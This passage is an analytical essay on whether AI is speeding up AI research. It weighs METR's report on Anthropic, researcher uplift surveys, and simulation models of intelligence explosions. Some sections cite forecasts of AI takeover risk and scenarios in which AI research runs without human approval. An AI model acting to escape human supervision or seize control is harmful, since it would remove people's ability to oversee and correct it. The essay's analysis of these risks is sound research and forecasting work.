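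A slightly lower elasticity of substitution changes the answer less. If σ is 0.83 instead of 1, with equal weights, the uplift needed is about 7. But if σ is 0.5, no uplift is enough, because extra labour can at most double research effort, and the table shows that it must rise 2.4 times. So if METR is right about both the pace and the role of AI, labour and experiments cannot be very strong complements at Anthropic today, unless AI has also made experiments more productive. This is indirect evidence on a question that Whitfill and Wu's historical data did not settle.

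### Keeping up the doubled pace

In the last step, Cotra raises the uplift needed to double the pace of progress from 4–9 to about 10. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so an uplift that is large enough at first becomes too small some months later. Hiring continues at about its old rate, so AI has to supply the difference.

Cotra allows for this only roughly, but the growth equation gives an estimate of its size. If algorithms improve at 2.4 times the old pace for six months, they end up about eight and a half months ahead of the old trend. Research effort, tripling every year, would have grown 2.2-fold in those extra eight and a half months. If extra labour has to supply all of this growth and has half the weight, the uplift must rise nearly 5-fold, from 6 to almost 30.

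An uplift of 10 corresponds to about two months at the faster pace, not six. Cotra's figure could still be right, because AI's contribution probably built up gradually, and with a weight of two thirds on labour the same six months would require an uplift of about 12. But the calculation gives little reason to choose 10, since plausible inputs can give any uplift from about 2 to 30.

By the same arithmetic, with equal weights, keeping the pace at 2.4 times the old one for another year would require the uplift to rise about 24-fold. A company can manage that for a while by rapidly increasing the share of its chips used for AI agents, as OpenAI did, or by making the agents much better, but not by hiring. Cotra stresses that a true tenfold uplift is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is worth far more than a team ten times the size.

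Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who say internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. The strength of this evidence depends on how well people can judge their own uplift.

### What people report and what trials measure

The best-known controlled evidence is from early 2025, which is old for this field. METR had experienced software developers do tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). METR has since collected more data and believes that AI speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025. But it considers the data very weak evidence of how much, because cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed which developers took part, and because some developers ran several agents at once, which made the time they spent on each task hard to measure.

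In spring 2026, METR instead surveyed technical workers, asking how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work was (METR, 2026). It expected higher answers on speed, since people can also use AI to quickly do things they would otherwise not have bothered to do.

| Evidence | What it measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, early 2025 | Time per task | 19% longer |
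| METR survey, spring 2026 | Value of work, self-reported median | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR survey, spring 2026 | Speed of work, self-reported median | 3 times |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | Output, self-reported median | 4 times |
| Anthropic's code, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times |
| Informal reports at Anthropic, late 2026 | Uplift from internal models | about 12 times |

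The numbers increase down the table partly because the models got better and partly because the questions changed. The METR survey offers a cleaner comparison because the same people estimated the value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory. The trial had found that AI slowed developers down at roughly that time, although it measured time rather than value and involved different people.

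In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse, poorly framed questions. METR's previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Taken literally, a fourfold uplift means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes this test, and its author thought it very unlikely that the company's models were worth that much. An employee who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the time could sincerely answer "four" to a survey and still fail this test.

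Counting code avoids the problem of self-judgement but introduces others. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, argues that the rise still implies a more than twofold uplift. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If code then has a weight of one third in a Cobb–Douglas model of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles the output. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job.

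The evidence supports an uplift of at least twofold at Anthropic by mid-2026, and perhaps threefold or fourfold. The twelvefold figure is much less secure, because it is informal and the people who gave it face the same difficulties as the survey respondents. But it refers to newer and stronger models, so the older figures don't rule it out.

Even a tenfold or twelvefold uplift would probably leave the average gain per ECI point below the 15% threshold. To meet the threshold, a tenfold uplift would have to come within 15 points, and a twelvefold one within 16. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's models have improved since.

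The gain per point might have been higher recently. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the threshold if it took no more than seven points. The leading models would gain seven points in five months at the earlier pace of about 17 points a year, or in two and a half months at twice that pace. The two reports are about seven months apart, which again suggests that the gain per point was below the threshold. Allowing for experiments would lower the gain per point further.

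This is consistent with METR's finding that the pace doubled, because adding chips and assigning more of them to AI agents can speed up progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining.

### Has human work become the bottleneck?

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR would probably have noticed if human supervision were already holding Anthropic back severely. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR examined review time or the supply of people who choose research directions.

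The uplift figures limit how large the fixed human part can be. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a researcher's work four times as fast, the parts that AI has not sped up took at most a quarter of the original time. For a twelvefold uplift, they took at most about 8%, which would fit Anthropic's claim that setting the direction of research is a single-digit fraction of the work. If the true uplift is only twofold, they could have taken up to half of the original time, and human labour might limit progress much sooner.

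The gap between uplift and overall progress is weaker evidence of a human limit than it may appear. If a company's researchers work four times as fast but its models improve only twice as fast, something must be slowing progress. Cotra's calculation explains gaps of this size with training compute and experiments alone, without a separate human step. Adding a human step would raise the uplift needed on the remaining work, and the published figures don't show how much of the delay comes from each cause.

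More direct evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR study that compared the cost of improvements by people and by AI agents. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result for agents comes from a single run, and newer models may go further. Still, it suggests that people contributed something that more AI labour could not replace, even on a task where success is measured by training time.

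Most of the evidence of acceleration also concerns well-specified tasks, so it would barely show a shortage of people to judge open-ended research. It would not show a shortage that is about to begin, either. As in the earlier example with 240 approvals a year, Anthropic could progress rapidly for a year and still be only a few months from a limit on human supervision.

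## What the full simulation models predict

Researchers make forecasts by combining measurements like these with estimates of future computing power and of how much better software can get, then running a simulation. The main simulations represent research in different ways, but in all of them AI eventually does the research without people, and none includes a fixed limit on human supervision.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

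In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when companies would be able to afford the computing power to train an AI comparable to a human brain. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept this approach and added AI's help with research. Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model uses a version of Jones's law to calculate how much the combined work of people and AI improves software, which raises effective compute again.

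The length of the takeoff depends mainly on the gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of tasks and the amount it needs to do all of them. If the second amount is 10,000 times the first and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years, or less if AI speeds up the growth. People remain necessary until AI can do all tasks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that, with Davidson's settings, AI took about three years to go from 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and significantly superhuman AI followed within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding the feedback moved the median date for AI as capable as people from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project gives the model's original date as 2040 and says newer data on compute and algorithms bring it forward to the late 2020s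 or early 2030s.

Epoch AI's GATE model represents research feedback in much the same way and gives 2034 with its median settings.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts later, when a company first uses AI that can do all its research. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the human and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. The supply of chips then stays constant, and only software improves.

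The simulation has four inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input is how many times the pace of progress doubles each time the number of researchers doubles. Its median combines a λ of 0.6 with a labour weight of one half.

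The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time, using this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

As in the growth equation, doublings get quicker only if r is above 1. But in the simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit of software, so every explosion eventually slows down.

Forethought estimates that software had recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up makes the first doubling take about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the second takes about 3% less time. At this rate of decline, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. With every input at its median, progress speeds up by roughly a quarter to a third over the first four or five months, then slows. The first year brings about four years of AI progress, almost the same as if the pace had stayed constant after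 the initial jump.

### Where the three main inputs come from

Forethought estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. Five AI researchers' direct answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software progress, and their answers about separate sources of progress implied 28-fold. Other researchers estimated how much slower they would work with a tenth of the computing power, which implied 21-fold. In a simple growth model, running 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and making each think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15-fold. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't lead to duplicated work.

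Forethought chose a median of eight to be conservative, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the lower end of the range is too low. METR's main estimate is that AI had already sped up Anthropic's algorithmic progress about 2.4-fold, assuming algorithms contributed half of past progress. That exceeds the simulation's twofold minimum, even though Anthropic had not automated all its research. The two speedups are measured against different starting periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

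The estimate of r began with data on computer vision and went through five adjustments.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find methods that need ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
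| Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The range around the final figure gives a 58% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. The adjustments affect that figure more than the starting data does. Without the fifth step, the method would give about 2.1. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past efficiency gains depended on growing scale, that step may be too small, and lowering the final figure by another sixth would bring it to 1.

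How far software is from its limits is even more speculative. Forethought assumed that training the first fully capable AI researcher would take about 10^28 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. After accounting for uncertainty, it estimated that matching human efficiency would require an efficiency gain of two to six factors of ten. It then allowed another four to ten factors of ten for learning more efficiently than people do.

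Part of that second allowance comes from the brain having far more connections than it has experience to train them with. By the rules that work for language models, a better balance between the two could save a factor of more than 10,000. AI could save more by learning only from relevant, well-explained material and by using methods that biology rules out. Multiplying these guesses gave up to 14 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reduced to 10 orders of magnitude in case some of the savings overlapped.

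The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute a year. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI measured was much smaller, about 100-fold over three years for GPT-2.

### What the simulation predicts

Forethought used the *Monte Carlo method*, running the simulation many times with each input drawn at random from its range. The share of runs with a given outcome is the estimated chance of that outcome.

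In this model, chips contributed half of past AI progress, so achieving three years of AI progress in one year through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column shows the chance if software kept improving at the pace of its initial jump, without later speeding up, slowing down or reaching a limit.

| AI progress | Time taken | Average software speed-up needed | Chance in the simulation | Chance from the jump alone |
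|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 6 | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 20 | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 18 | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 60 | 12% | 0% |

The two columns are almost the same in the first two rows because runs that speed up after the jump roughly balance runs that slow down. Over a whole year, then, the assumed size of the jump matters most. The feedback matters much more for short bursts. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months and accounts for all of the chance of ten years' progress in that time.

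Three years of AI progress is a lot. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's o3. Forethought thinks AI could progress more than ten times as fast as before for a year, but that 30 times as fast would require a major change in how AI works.

Adding time to retrain models hardly changes the results. In another variant, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of an extreme outcome, ten years' progress in one year, then nearly doubles from 17% to 32%, mainly because the variant starts further from the limits and with a higher r. Forethought nevertheless regards this as consistent with its main conclusion.

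The simulation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1, so a shortage of chips slows progress without capping it. It also assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments, make AI safe or assess legal risks. Forethought says it does not have much confidence in the specific numbers.

### The takeoff in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate research and become superintelligent. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

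The forecast behind it uses a different method from Davidson and Houlden's. It estimates how long people alone would need to reach each milestone, and then how much AI would speed up the work. For example, if people needed five years to reach a milestone and AI made research 20 times as fast, it would take three months. According to Forethought, the estimated speed-up was fivefold for an AI that codes as well as the best people and 417-fold for a superhuman AI researcher.

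The forecast depends on these speed-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that many modest improvements to the research process compound into a takeoff of about a year. The estimated speed-ups account for limited computing power, which AI could use more efficiently by running smaller experiments and wasting fewer of them. But people matter less after each milestone and become unnecessary once AI is better than they are at all of research. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives only about a 20% chance of a faster explosion than AI 2027's.

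The *AI 2027* forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

### Criticism of the early model

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, attacked the forecast of when AI would automate coding, which determines when the takeoff begins. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, released a revised model in June 2025. titotal thought it dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood.

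One disputed choice was to let METR's time horizon grow super-exponentially even without AI helping with research. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. Even if that is true, it does not show when growth will become faster than exponential. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. A forecast of this kind can depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI can do now.

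*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same project, acknowledges that people disagree strongly about this shape and that the choice can change predictions vastly. It gives most weight to another measure, the uplift AI gives programmers. In Kokotajlo's version, uplift was 2 in August 2026, the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and full automation of coding corresponded to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation of coding at about May 2028.

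In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, whereas research uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A co-author of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction. Higher revenue is a good sign that AI is useful, but it does not answer the objection about research uplift.

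### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's next model divides the automation of research into three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, until a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI.
2. AI improves its *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

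The model's first stage projects METR's time horizon forward, adjusting for changes in computing power, labour and AI's help with research. People still write code in this stage and supply research taste in the second, but the model has no role for them in the third.

Research taste matters most because a company with plenty of AI programmers will run short of computing power for experiments, and better taste gets more from each experiment. In the earlier case where experiments were the scarce input, progress accelerated only if each doubling of efficiency provided about 1.8 times as many useful experiments. Making each experiment about 1.8 times as valuable would have the same effect. The AI Futures Project calls acceleration from taste alone a "taste-only singularity", which happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

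In some runs AI goes from matching the best researchers to superintelligence within months, while in others progress fades until the company gets more chips. With Lifland's settings, the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence was 26% within one year and 43% within three. He raised these estimates to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and with the wider economy.

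The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. This was mostly because the forecasters had changed how they modelled AI's help with research, not because of new data. In particular, they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed. The August update made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower by including the time needed to train each improved model. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps would make the takeoff from automated coding to expert-level AI last at least six months. Human review could be one of those steps, though he did not name it.

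### The November 2026 update

METR's report on Anthropic then contradicted the model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive settings had given this a chance of under 4%. This speed-up came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, although the project's August update had found research uplift well behind the scenario. The December model had reduced its estimate of the speed-up before full automation, but that speed-up turned out larger than expected.

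Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI will match the best human researchers.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the exponential growth of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of its research Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
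| Keep only runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters on the team now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Much of the evidence behind these methods comes from Anthropic, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The February date is the least secure. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the few runs that matched METR's estimate. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those runs may match for the wrong reasons. They typically assume that AI's research taste had already reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. The August update mentions unpublished results that support this on tasks with checkable answers,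 but in Anthropic's test, models rarely improved on researchers' good decisions. Requiring the runs to also match a slower pace in May 2026 moves the date back.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error but reached no firm conclusion. Because the model was wrong in a way they had thought very unlikely, its next forecast should have wide margins in both directions.

### Objections to the update

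In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes AI that does AI research from AI that beats experts at everything. METR's evidence concerns the first. Getting from the first to the second may require data from other fields, which faster AI research would not supply. The model assumes that this step is just another research milestone, which METR's report cannot confirm because its evidence doesn't cover the step. This is a strong objection to the forecast for expert-level AI, and it fits Cunningham and colleagues' argument that AI could improve rapidly at narrow tasks while other abilities lag.

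Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. METR's finding does not rule this out, because it is about compute for training, not for experiments. If the extra compute for experiments accounts for much of the speed-up, AI's share is lower than METR guessed and the 1.7 is too high.

Davidson divides the loop into three links and reaches a more moderate conclusion. He thinks the link from more capable AI to more research labour is much stronger than he had believed, because labour rose a great deal while ECI scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The link from research effort to better AI also looks a little stronger. But we can't tell from a doubled pace whether a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's rate, and he calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

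Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. In the AI 2027 scenario, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time was more than 100 times as long as in either company's real work. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's tests were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is good evidence that benchmark horizons don't describe ordinary work. It is weaker evidence against the November update, which relies more on the pace of progress and on uplift, but those measures have their own problems with messy tasks.

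Even without such errors, the dates would be fragile, because a small change in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when something happens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

### The models compared

| Model | What drives the result most | When people stop being necessary | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Extra effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% of tasks | When AI can do every task | About three years from 20% to 100% of jobs |
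| GATE | Computing power needed for human-level AI | When AI can do every task | Human-level AI in 2034 |
| AI 2027 | Estimated speed-up at each milestone | When AI surpasses human researchers | Takeoff of about one year |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Initial speed-up from full automation | Before the simulation starts | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | How fast AI's research taste improves | When AI's taste matches the best researcher's | 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding, with Lifland's settings |
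| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | The estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast | As in the December model | AI that matches the best researchers, probably in 2027 |

The results are not directly comparable because the models start from different points. Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can do all the research, whereas the takeoff in the December 2025 model begins when AI can do the coding but may still need people to choose the experiments. A one-year takeoff in the December 2025 model could therefore include many months in which the research still depends on people.

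The models agree that automation would speed up research a lot, partly because most use a version of Jones's law and the later ones borrow one another's estimates. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among several independent forecasts would be.

### Adding a ceiling

In the earlier example, two months of human work per generation kept progress from ever exceeding six times its original pace. If the same cap applied to Davidson and Houlden's results, the 6 to 16 years' worth of progress that remain before software reaches its limits would take at least 1 to 2.7 years, however strong the feedback was. This calculation illustrates the effect of a supervision limit and is not a forecast.

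By Amdahl's law, a smaller human share of the work gives a higher cap. The table assumes that AI makes everything else instant.

| Human share of the original time | Highest possible speed-up | Time for 6 years' progress | Time for 11 years' progress | Time for 16 years' progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 6 | 12 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| 9% | 11 | 6.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
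| 1% | 100 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |

A sixfold cap would rule out three of the four outcomes that Forethought reported. Ten years' progress in one year requires a tenfold pace, three years' progress in four months requires ninefold, and ten years' progress in four months requires 30-fold. Three years' progress in one year would still be possible, and its chance might not fall much below 57%, since a steady threefold pace is enough.

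Even at the cap, one year could bring as much progress as the six years between GPT-2 and o3. The cap would prevent the most extreme bursts of progress, but most people would still consider the takeoff very fast.

A sixfold cap would also have little effect on the date when AI matches the best human researchers. Anthropic's pace in late 2026 was about twice the old pace, so the cap would leave a lot of room to speed up further before that point. It would matter mainly afterwards, when these simulations assume that people no longer have to approve anything.

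## Forecasts that rest on judgement

The simulations depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, and small changes in them can reverse the result. For example, the returns to research for AI software could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1, a range that includes values on both sides of the threshold of 1. To judge which side is more likely, forecasters have to weigh evidence that doesn't fit neatly into a model, such as AI's record in mathematics. Many therefore estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion directly.

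### Why two forecasts are hard to compare

Researchers often collect such estimates by asking a panel a fixed question and reporting the median answer, which depends heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later date allows time for employers to adopt the machines, but that probably doesn't explain the whole 69-year gap. Even when the definition stays the same, asking in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

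Individual forecasters often choose which event to forecast. Mowshowitz lists several that people have in mind when they discuss how much time is left, including AI with a particular ability, AI research that runs without people, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These events could be years apart. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics make in a calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. She suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but don't worry much about it, expect this number to stay low.

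Estimates of research uplift have similar problems. Anthropic's staff reported their twelvefold uplift through emoji reactions in an informal poll. Tadepalli doubts that they would also say AI had made them 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, an older model. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli calculates equals about a 1.3-fold uplift. But this is the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than over working without AI, which explains part of the gap between the two estimates.

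### METR's pilot study

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight of the 18 participants had experience forecasting AI progress, and most of them also had technical training or research experience. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, for example, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years. The median forecast was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought improvements made after initial training were the part of the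 process most likely to speed up.

METR also asked how particular discoveries would change these answers. Assuming that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly moved, to 20.5%. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts METR asked considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not. One possible reason for the difference is that they expected the work left to people to limit progress until AI could do all of it.

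The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, but the superforecasters were split on this, so the groups were partly answering different questions.

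With eight experts, the median depends on the middle two answers. METR warns that some of its results are fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

### What happened after the pilot

METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled measures something different from the threefold acceleration, although the two figures seem close. METR's estimate covers one company for about a year, uses benchmark scores instead of effective compute, and has a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

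The choice of baseline alone could determine whether the acceleration reaches threefold. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration came on top of that, its pace in late 2026 was about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024. Using the 1.4-fold figure for all developers instead gives about 2.7 times. However, a one-point gain in ECI may not always represent the same growth in effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last two years to count. The probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029 now looks much higher than 8%, and probably higher than 20%, but the evidence does not show that one has begun.

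A newer survey gives another reason to think the panels were too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a difficult programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. When the institute published the results, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the score was a rough measure. But the institute had found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks too.

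### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Cotra inferred from it that AI had sped up researchers about tenfold. She thinks a reasonable default is that the speed-up will keep growing as AI improves. If it compounds like this, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, an essay that calls for government action, Linch (2026) thinks AI could surpass people in every domain as early as 2028 or 2029 if the pace of progress doubles once. If the pace keeps doubling, Linch considers 2027 plausible. The table shows how many years of progress, at the old pace, each pattern would produce from the start of 2027.

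| Pace of AI progress | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2 years | 4 years |
| Four times the old pace in 2027, eight times in 2028 | 4 years | 12 years |
| Four times the old pace in early 2027, then doubles every six months | 6 years | 30 years |

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and she had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted. In the growth models, her extrapolation depends on how strongly research effort responds to better AI. By the earlier calculation, keeping up the present pace for another year could require uplift to rise about 24-fold, and doubling the pace again would require more. If uplift kept rising through 2027 but models still improved only about twice as fast as they used to, that would be evidence against compounding.

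### Christiano's November talks

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures on AI risk in November 2026, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then interviewed him (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to METR's finding and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

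Christiano's estimates of the danger vary greatly with the conditions attached to them. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, but significantly above 10% if developers proceed without precautions that slow them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. These figures are compatible because the first allows for some caution and the last has no time limit.

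Christiano thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still learn enough that people would have little chance of competing with it. His forecast therefore depends on how much progress in narrow, checkable tasks carries over to broad ability. If models became far better at AI research and mathematics during 2027 but hardly improved at unfamiliar work in the outside world, his view would look much weaker.

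Waiting a year to see whether superintelligence arrives would be a poor test of Christiano's forecast. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in Christiano and in a sceptic who gives superintelligence a 5% chance. If the year passes without superintelligence, their confidence in Christiano should fall only from 50% to about 41%. If superintelligence arrives, their confidence in him should rise to about 87%.

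In Christiano's forecast, people can slow progress by choice. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks securing them would take at least months and possibly a year. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and carry on. In the growth equation, a pause in algorithmic work would hold algorithmic efficiency constant, although companies could still add chips. Christiano acknowledges that few people share his view.

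### Patel's change of view

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away.

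The main reason is mathematics, where AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Ord has argued that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a method makes training more efficient. He also cites an argument that researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas, which AI now does well.

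If Patel is right, the share of research that only people can do is already small and will shrink quickly. The obvious objection is that someone still has to decide what to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a critic who says that most of the work in building general AI lies in finding measures that AI cannot game. He suggests several such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A method that improves one kind of ability often improves others too, as happened with the Transformer, which was designed for translation.

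Patel also had a student compare training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did, and most of the gain in data came from improved filtering and AI-generated text. AI researchers can do both without being experts in other fields. This is useful evidence about learning from text, but it is less helpful for jobs where little of what workers do has been recorded. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. If AI found many improvements on the measures he suggests and the resulting models were still poor at jobs like that, his argument would be much weaker.

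### Can software improve enough on its own?

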